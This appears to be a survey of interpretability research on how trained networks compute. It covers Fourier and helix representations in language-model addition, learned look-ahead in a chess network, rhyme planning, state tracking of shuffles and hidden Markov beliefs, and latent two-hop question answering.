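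The researchers used a Fourier transform to separate these patterns into waves. A wave with a period of 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it has the same value at 8, 18 and 108 and can identify a number's last digit but not its size. A wave with a period of several hundred can show roughly how large a number is, but it changes too gradually to identify the last digit. Among the short waves, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The sum of just the five largest waves in the final logits peaked at 108.

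The researchers then deleted either the short waves (periods of about 10 or less) or the long ones from the outputs of attention layers, MLP layers or both. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves deleted | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainder) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors matched the roles of the waves. Without long waves from the MLPs, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves from attention, they were off by less than 6.

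The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it developed no waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by 1. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54% right. When the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model and kept them fixed during training, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

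### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers proposed that the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ follows a formula:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

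The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first term places it on a line. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. On the period-10 helix, 36 and 46 have the same angle, but 46 is one turn further along.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activity at that number's token with either the real activity from the correct sum, the helix's approximation of it, or a generic approximation that keeps the nine directions in which the activity varies most. The helix also uses nine terms. The table shows the largest rise in the right answer's logit at any layer, for addition and five other tasks.

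| Task | Real activity | Generic approximation | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does better than the generic approximation on the first three tasks and worse on the last three. The equation is the most surprising failure, because the answer is simply $a$, though the gap there is small. Numbers in GPT-J therefore seem to have some structure that the helix leaves out. For addition, the fit held up when the researchers fitted $C$ on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. It failed when they shuffled the order of the numbers, which shows that the formula cannot fit arbitrary data.

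### 36 + 59 on four dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the clock algorithm, in four steps:

1. Early layers represent $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a + b$.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn that helix into logits.

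Each period works like a dial. On the period-10 dial, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Adding them gives 1.5 turns, which leaves the pointer at half a turn, the position of 5. On the period-100 dial, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position of 95. This sum already includes the carry from 6 + 9, so no separate step carries a 1.

If each dial scores candidates by a cosine, as in the small networks, and we assume for illustration that all four dials count equally, the scores are as follows.

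| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The dials separate 95 easily from 94, barely from 85, and not at all from 195, so something else, such as the straight-line term, has to rule out 195. Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high.

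The table also suggests why a network would use dials instead of a simpler-looking number line. On a line, 94 and 95 are almost in the same place, so small inaccuracies matter. The researchers fitted a nearly straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and added numbers along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80%.

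Several experiments support steps 2 to 4. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. The helix for $a + b$, with nine terms, sometimes reproduced the effect of the last token's activity better than a generic approximation with 27. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80% of the tested sums right. The researchers also modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$:

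$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right) \right]$$

Here $d$ sets where each wave peaks and $c$ sets its strength. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's predictions preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance. The neurons mostly follow waves in $a$ and $b$ before layer 19, and waves in $a + b$ from layer 19 onwards.

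Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that in step 3 the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they could not isolate that computation. They have good evidence for its inputs and outputs, but much less for the rotation.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph and found two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for the rough size of each number feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for the last digits feed a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

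The approximate path only needs to estimate the sum to within 5. A slightly worse estimate makes the answer wrong by exactly 10, an error the dials also produce.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described school addition, with 6 + 9 = 15 and a carried 1. The attribution graph for the answer 95 in the same conversation again showed the two paths, not the carrying procedure. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in text and separately learns to do arithmetic through whatever weights make its predictions accurate.

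The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside written sums. In a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it is active where the model has to predict minute 45 as the end of an observation that began at minute 6. In a table of costs, it is active where the model has to add about $9,000 to an entry of $26,880, giving a number that starts with 35. It is also active in journal citations. The first volume of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

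The model can also use the result of such a lookup as an intermediate step. For the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push towards "9", but features that respond to the type of expression help later layers multiply the 9 by 3, and the model answers 27. So the model can apply the same lookup in many contexts, even though it covers only a narrow set of digit pairs.

### Rules as readings of a dial

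An ordinary neuron can't detect a sum directly, whatever procedure the network follows. It adds its inputs before applying a threshold, so its total input has the form $u(a) + v(b)$, and it fires when this is positive. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then

$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0,$$

so it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have different sums. A network built from such neurons needs intermediate units that each cover only some pairs, like Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9. The parts would look narrow even if together they carried out an exact rotation.

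Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B translate easily into dial positions. A neuron for even results corresponds to one position on the period-2 dial, one for results that end in 8 to a position on the period-10 dial, and one for a tens digit of 6 to a tenth of the period-100 dial. Ranges are harder to translate. A period-100 wave that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65, so describing a neuron that fires only for results from 150 to 180 also takes a longer wave or the straight-line term. A rule for differences divisible by 8 matches none of the periods in the helix.

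The layers in the two accounts are also roughly consistent. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 is in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, eight layers after a probe can first read the answer. It may be part of the step that turns a finished sum into logits, in which case it is weak evidence about how the model computed the sum.

This leaves a narrower disagreement about whether the rules are independent or one formula with a few adjustable numbers describes all the neurons for each period.

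### Why several explanations fit

Finding a helix for $a + b$ at the last token doesn't establish that the model computed the sum by rotation. Any method of addition has to leave the sum in a form that later layers can use. A lookup table with an entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" could write its result as the position of 5 on the period-10 circle, and the helix for $a + b$ would fit just as well. The same problem arose in small networks, where the clock and pizza algorithms produced similar outputs from similar inputs through different computations.

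Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one method among several in the same model. The helix for $a + b$ explains less of the activity in Llama 3.1 8B than in the two older models. They suspect the cause is Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and so can combine numbers in ways that GPT-J's neurons can't. Such a mixture would fit Beckmann and Queloz's argument that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with simple ones, so the useful question is which mechanisms handle a given task in a given model.

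The studies also disagree about which components perform the addition. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, attention layers supplied most of the information about remainders, while in GPT-J, MLP layers built the sum. Part of the difference may come from the method, since Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer adds directly to the logits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly measured the effect of replacing a component's activity.

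Waves in a model's number embeddings are weaker evidence still. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in large language models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, in simple word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number appears in training text. The waves probably arise because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than numbers such as 47.

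The researchers also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, and a transformer on the same text. The LSTM had the larger period-10 wave, but a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. The size of the wave reflects the distance between the average positions of numbers with different last digits, so the wave can be large even when the numbers in each group scatter so widely that the groups overlap. In large models the groups are usually distinct, and probes recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models of up to 671 billion parameters. Those models could therefore use a dial, but this doesn't show that they do.

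### What would tell the accounts apart

Rotation should still give correct sums on ranges of numbers left out of training, where narrow rules should fail. The unseen sums in the GPT-2 XL study don't test this, because they came from the same range as the training sums, so overlapping rules would cover them too. A better test would withhold whole ranges of sums from pretraining. This looks feasible at small scale, since Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on text in which they had altered the numbers.

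Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's errors of −10 come from forgotten carries, which can happen only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference in how often these errors occurred on such sums and on others. This is evidence against digit-by-digit addition in GPT-J, but it doesn't distinguish rotation from a rough estimate combined with a last digit, since neither needs a carrying step. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the errors to the conversion from helix to logits, where candidates 10 away from the answer also score highly and GPT-J slightly favours smaller numbers.

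The clock algorithm in language models is far more limited than one that adds numbers of any length, which would be hard to mistake for a patchwork of heuristics. In GPT-J, number representations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate representation. Numbers that span several tokens need a further procedure to join the pieces, and they may also give a model more reason to develop circular representations. When Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition, those that wrote answers in several tokens had to compute each token modulo 1,000 and developed circular representations. When the answer was a single token, the representations depended on the optimizer, the method that updates the weights in training. Two models with equal scores on the same task may therefore have learned different methods.

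### The same neurons as rules and as a dial

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to connect neurons to circular representations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model answers that question by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle of 12 and could plausibly have rotated that circle instead.

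To show this, the researchers searched for a few directions in the residual stream where swapping activity between prompts changes the answer as if one quantity had changed. At the last token, they could swap the month or the offset almost perfectly just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, swapping the month worked far less often, and the sum had appeared. Moving the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. Moving the sum from a month question into an addition gave the expected number more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. Some of those numbers were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, as you would expect from a period-100 dial with nothing to fix the hundreds digit.

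The model could also compute the sum correctly and still answer the question wrong. On months questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the same swap produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time.

Twenty-eight neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of the adding. Silencing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circular representation with the same period. Most of them are active in the same way in sums involving months, weekdays and hours.

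Taken one at a time, these neurons look like heuristics. One period-5 neuron multiplies two readings, one that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and one that is high when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. This is an entry in a lookup table for remainders, much like Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9. Two other neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Silencing just those two shifts probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect from removing a parity rule.

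Yet each neuron's output is also an arrow on its group's dial. For 18:00 plus four hours, the arrows in each of the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 add up to one that points close to 22 on that group's dial. Unrelated rules would be unlikely to combine this way. In this layer, the neuron-level account seems right about the individual neurons, and the rotation account better describes how they combine.

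Feucht and colleagues don't show that the dials account for all of the model's addition. To steer the model by turning them, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use other information. They probably missed some neurons with long periods, because when they kept only the 28 neurons, most of the lost accuracy was on sums of two large numbers. They also studied only addition, in one model. In GPT-J, the helix fell furthest behind the generic approximation on multiplication by 1.5, so a compact account of how a model adds may not extend to how it multiplies.

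## Look-ahead and state tracking in trained networks, 2024 to 2026

A rule that responds only to the present input can get a sum nearly right but be badly wrong about a chess move, because giving up a knight usually loses the game but occasionally forces a win two turns later. A network benefits most from a real procedure on tasks like chess, where the right output depends on steps that the input doesn't show. Since 2024, researchers have found parts of such procedures in several networks.

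### A chess network that looks two turns ahead

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. In normal play, a separate program explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that program. On its own, the network picks a move in one forward pass and still earns a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A move's logit depends only on the final vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands, so the researchers guessed that the network might also store each future move on that move's own start and landing squares.

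They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. They dropped the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules might be enough for those, and the puzzles that Leela itself got wrong. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4.

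For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change, such as a missing piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched in activity from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

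Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight linking those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a bigger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the moves of one kind of piece, such as a knight or a rook. Stopping the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe that started from the first move's landing square identified the third move's 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

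This is good evidence that Leela represents a later move in its own best line and uses it to choose the first move. It doesn't show that Leela does general search, which would compare several lines and look further ahead in positions that need it. Jenner and colleagues followed only the correct line and could not explain how the network finds it.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed longer lines in the same network. Patching the fifth move's landing square also had an effect in most types of puzzle, and a probe could still weakly read the seventh move's. The head in layer 12 seemed to work the same way from the fifth move to the third as from the third to the first, as it would in an algorithm. But the conditions it depended on were more like those of a heuristic. It responded most when the opponent captured the piece that had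 just moved, and not at all when the player's next move landed where the opponent had just moved. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in lines that didn't.

Cruz also found 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other, so the network compares at least two lines in such positions. Cruz accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could produce all of these results.

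Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied a version of the logit lens to every layer and looked for puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final layer got wrong. They found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under similar filters. The third move was still readable in these puzzles, and patching its square still affected the probability of the right first move. Of these puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

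The network's late layers increasingly favoured moves that reduce danger to the player's own side. When the researchers pushed the activity at layer 13 against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved. Avoiding sacrifices is a sensible heuristic in most positions, but here it seems to override an answer that look-ahead had already found. The researchers measured safety with formulas from another engine, Stockfish, and have not identified the components that override the answer.

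Leela's network was trained to predict the result of a search through many continuations, so looking ahead lowered its training loss. The training target does not explain the lost puzzles, because the same search puts 93.1% of its weight on the right move in those positions.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Next-word prediction gives a language model no such target, but Lindsey and colleagues found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku too. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", so the model represented possible rhymes before it began the second line rather than only when it reached the end.

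Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed words in the middle of the line, so that they led up to "habit". The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, a poem about a bot called Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green". But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed the features.

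Choosing an end word and then writing towards it is a two-step procedure, in which the second step depends on the first and works for different words. The choice of word looks more like a set of heuristics, since the sound of "it" promotes several candidates at once. The second step doesn't seem to check whether the chosen word rhymes. When researchers injected "green", the model wrote towards "green" even after a line that ended in "light".

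In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. They argue that being able to read the future word from the model's activity is not enough, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future without needing a plan. For couplets, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes positions where a probe can read the rhyme from positions where swapping in activity from a different rhyme redirects the output.

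Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". Silencing the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening those features fivefold corrected many failures, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these mid-sized models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

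The Qwen3 models planned much less when they had to finish couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time on 985 first lines, and they often settled on a rhyme early. But the planned rhyme seldom influenced the words before it, whereas in Haiku it did. The difference could come from size or training. Rhyme may also suit planning unusually well, because the first line fixes the sound of a word that comes many tokens later.

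### Combining changes instead of replaying them

Unlike look-ahead, state tracking requires a network to work out the combined effect of events that have already happened. Othello-GPT has too few layers to do this one move at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task that allows a faster method. They trained language models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on series of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every shuffle.

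You can combine shuffles without knowing how the objects were arranged at the start. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two has the same effect as one larger shuffle, and so does any longer series. A network can therefore combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on:

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\ell-1}$$

Here $h_{t,0}$ is shuffle number $t$, and $h_{t,\ell}$ is the combined shuffle at that position after layer $\ell$. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers can cover 128, enough for a series of 100. This works because three objects have only six possible shuffles, and five have 120, so a network can store how any two combine. Two Othello moves can't be summarized as compactly, because the discs they flip depend on the rest of the board.

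Some networks appeared to use this procedure, which the researchers call the associative algorithm. Others added a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a shuffle takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Counting the odd shuffles in a series gives the parity of the result and rules out half the possible orders. These networks computed parity in their early layers and found the rest of the answer by combining shuffles in stages.

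The researchers saw the difference inside the networks. In those with the shortcut, a probe could read parity from early layers, and some early attention heads attended almost only to odd shuffles. To test how the networks combined shuffles, they changed the first shuffle in a series and then restored the original activity at the start of the sequence, one layer at a time. In deeper layers they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to bring back the original answer, as expected if the networks used the associative algorithm. They found no sign of step-by-step tracking, but they caution that a network running some other procedure could produce the same results.

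Parity resembles a heuristic because it narrows down the possible answers without settling on one, but it is an exact test and never rules out the correct answer. The networks that relied on it generalized less well. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy fell steeply, so even the procedure that doesn't rely on parity is an algorithm only for series of limited length. In the networks that relied on parity, parity stayed correct on longer series than the full order did.

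Which procedure a network learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and little on its size. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the shortcut if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases. Sometimes changing only the order of the training examples changed the outcome. The researchers could also steer the outcome by training networks on another task first. Networks that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the shortcut, while networks that first learned to predict the next item in sequences with a statistical pattern always learned the associative algorithm.

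### A belief that a model contains but does not use

Exact tracking is harder when the state is hidden and the clues are noisy. Suppose you want to know the weather in a distant town, but can see only whether a friend there carries an umbrella each day. A hidden Markov model describes situations like this. A hidden state changes at random with fixed probabilities, and each state produces visible symbols with probabilities of its own. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and to update it after every symbol:

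$$b_t(j) \propto B_{j,o_t} \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $B_{j,o_t}$ is the probability that state $j$ produces the current symbol $o_t$.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave such sequences to 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no special training. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of the optimal method. A probe also recovered the optimal belief almost perfectly from Qwen3 1.7B. Both results suggest that the models update a belief using something like the formula above.

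To test this, the researchers swapped activity between sequences with different beliefs and checked whether the predicted symbol changed to match. In Qwen3, the swap worked in later layers, but in the first three it failed on sequences where the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, even though the belief was already readable there. A count of which symbol usually follows the current one was also readable, but editing it did almost nothing on those sequences. On sequences where the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, the same edit worked almost as well as editing the optimal belief.

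The clearest mismatch was in OLMo 2 1B, which predicted the sequences less well. A probe could read the belief, but even replacing the model's entire residual stream vector at a given layer and position didn't shift its predictions to match the new belief. A swap counted as successful only if it produced the prediction the new belief implies, so a model that predicts badly could fail the test even if the swap changed its output. Whether or not the output changed, the belief that the probe found was not determining OLMo's predictions.

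The edits that worked best across both kinds of sequence were to estimates based on the last few symbols. The simplest version adds up a separate set of scores for each recent symbol:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} W_i\,u_{t-i}$$

The vector $u_{t-i}$ marks which symbol appeared $i$ steps ago, and the model must estimate the tables $W_i$ from the sequence itself. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations of this kind, even where a longer memory would improve predictions. The method is simple to describe and adapts to each new sequence, but it adds up clues much as Pythia does when recalling facts, and it doesn't track the hidden state exactly. The evidence is not decisive, because all the candidate methods estimate the same probabilities, and an edit aimed at one often shifts the others.

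Language models' use of a window of recent symbols doesn't come only from training on ordinary text, which may do little to reward exact inference about artificial sequences. A one-layer transformer that the researchers trained on a single hidden Markov model also learned to use such a window. Attention can gather a few recent symbols in one layer, while the optimal update depends on the previous step's belief.

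### How much the positive cases cover

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their filters kept 2.5% of the puzzles. In 83% of these, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's first reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to take a sacrificed piece. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the rest.

The shuffling networks trained on hundreds of thousands of series of the same kind, and it remains open whether a language model uses either procedure to follow a story or a computer program. The hidden Markov models had at most four hidden states and eight symbols. The word-injection experiments on Haiku showed that the model can write towards a chosen ending, but not how often it does so in prose, where nothing has to rhyme. None of these studies measured how often a network runs a multi-step procedure on its normal inputs.

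## Answering two-step questions without writing the steps, 2024 to 2026

Chess and shuffled objects reward a network for chaining steps, but ordinary text seldom requires it. Questions that join two facts are a more everyday test. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", you can recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and then that his mother was called Lula. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the unstated middle term, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. In symbols,

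$$e_2 = r_1(e_1), \qquad e_3 = r_2(e_2)$$

where $e_1$ is "Superstition", $r_1$ is "singer of", $e_2$ is the bridge entity, $r_2$ is "mother of" and $e_3$ is the answer.

A model that writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder" before answering splits the question into two separate lookups. Doing both in one forward pass is called latent reasoning, and it would take much less storage than memorizing every combined answer. For example, a model that stores the birth years of 10,000 people, spread over a century, and the winners of ten annual prizes over that century needs 11,000 facts. Storing who won each prize in each person's birth year would take 100,000. But the second lookup needs the result of the first, so latent reasoning uses more layers than retrieving a stored answer, which takes a single lookup.

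### Right answers that need only one step

A right answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that the model took two steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a sentence that a model has to complete with the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get there without 1984 in two ways:

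- The subject and the answer may appear together in the training text. Plenty of documents mention both Scarlett Johansson and the United States, so her name alone raises the score of the right answer.
- The answer may be a common one for questions of that form. A model that completes "hosted in the country of" with "United States" will often be right whoever the question is about.

Both shortcuts are heuristics, and neither uses information about the 1984 Olympics. They are also hard to exclude without deliberate effort. Yang and colleagues checked an earlier set of two-step questions about celebrities against one public training corpus and found the subject and the answer in the same document for 85% of the questions.

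### First signs in Llama 2

Nine months earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had looked for the two steps inside the model instead of counting right answers. They wrote 45,595 questions of 52 types and ran them through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To detect the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to him, either by naming another song ("Thriller") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model were not working out who the singer was, the original description should give the higher log probability half the time. At the best layer of the smallest model, it did so 71% of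 the time against another song and 63% against another relation. In the largest model, these figures rose to 78% and 76%.

To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the residual stream in the direction that most increased the score for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three model sizes, compared with 50% by chance. Unlike the first hop, the second did not become stronger with size.

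In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in 46% of cases when the comparison used another song and in 38% when it used another relation, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate varied widely between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types exceeded 64%, the rate you would expect if each hop succeeded independently 80% of the time. One of the strongest types asked for the national anthem of the country led by a named president.

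These tests count only the direction of a change, so one that makes the model's predictions very slightly more consistent scores the same as one that determines the answer. The results therefore show that a route from the bridge to the answer exists, but not that models usually use it. Yang and colleagues don't claim that they do, and suspect that models combine several routes, from simple word associations to two-step lookups.

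### A test without the usual shortcuts

The November 2024 study measured how often models answer correctly when the shortcuts are unlikely to help. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. They also removed questions where a name suggests the bridge, as "University of Washington" suggests the United States. Natalie Portman could stay because her name doesn't suggest Israel, where she was born.

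The researchers then filtered the questions separately for each model. They kept only questions for which the model answered correctly about each of the two facts separately. They asked each question again with the subject made generic, so that "Scarlett Johansson" became "the person", and dropped it if the model still answered correctly. They also dropped cases where the model wrote the bridge before its answer. Latent composability is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly.

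| Bridge entity | Questions before each model's filter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The last row is a poor measure of how well the models compose facts in general, because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. The same models would have scored ten times higher on a test made mostly of country questions. The country scores come from few questions, though, because most people and places appear somewhere alongside their country's anthem or founding date, and the filter removes those cases. The other two types, cities and universities, had only 33 and 58 questions.

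Yang and colleagues checked whether a remaining shortcut explained the high country scores. When they removed every question whose subject and answer appear together in Google's search results, the scores fell by a relative 3% on average in the five models with enough questions left. They speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often, which would give a model more practice at chaining them, but this remains untested.

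Written reasoning removed most of the difference between countries and years. GPT-4o got 92.8% of all the questions right when it could write out the steps. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with written steps, 96% of its failures came from writing the wrong bridge, so once it had written the right year, it almost always found the right winner or host. Telling it to think step by step "only internally" left its accuracy at 6.1%. The model evidently knew the second fact and could use it when the year was written in the text, but rarely when the year was represented only in its internal activity.

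Average scores were about three times as high on a test with the same mix of question types but without the filters against shortcuts. The filters remove every question where a shortcut is possible, whether or not the model uses it, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of ordinary right answers come from shortcuts.

The researchers could check the whole training run of one model, OLMo 7B, because it has public training data and 557 saved checkpoints. During training, it learned both facts needed for 110 questions that it could not answer by guessing and whose subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some checkpoint. In 12 of the 13, it did so only after learning both facts, as composition requires. This is good evidence that pretraining alone can produce latent reasoning, and that such reasoning is rare in a model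 of this size.

### Larger and newer models

In the same study, larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning. On questions where both models knew both facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Size helped much more when the models wrote out their reasoning.

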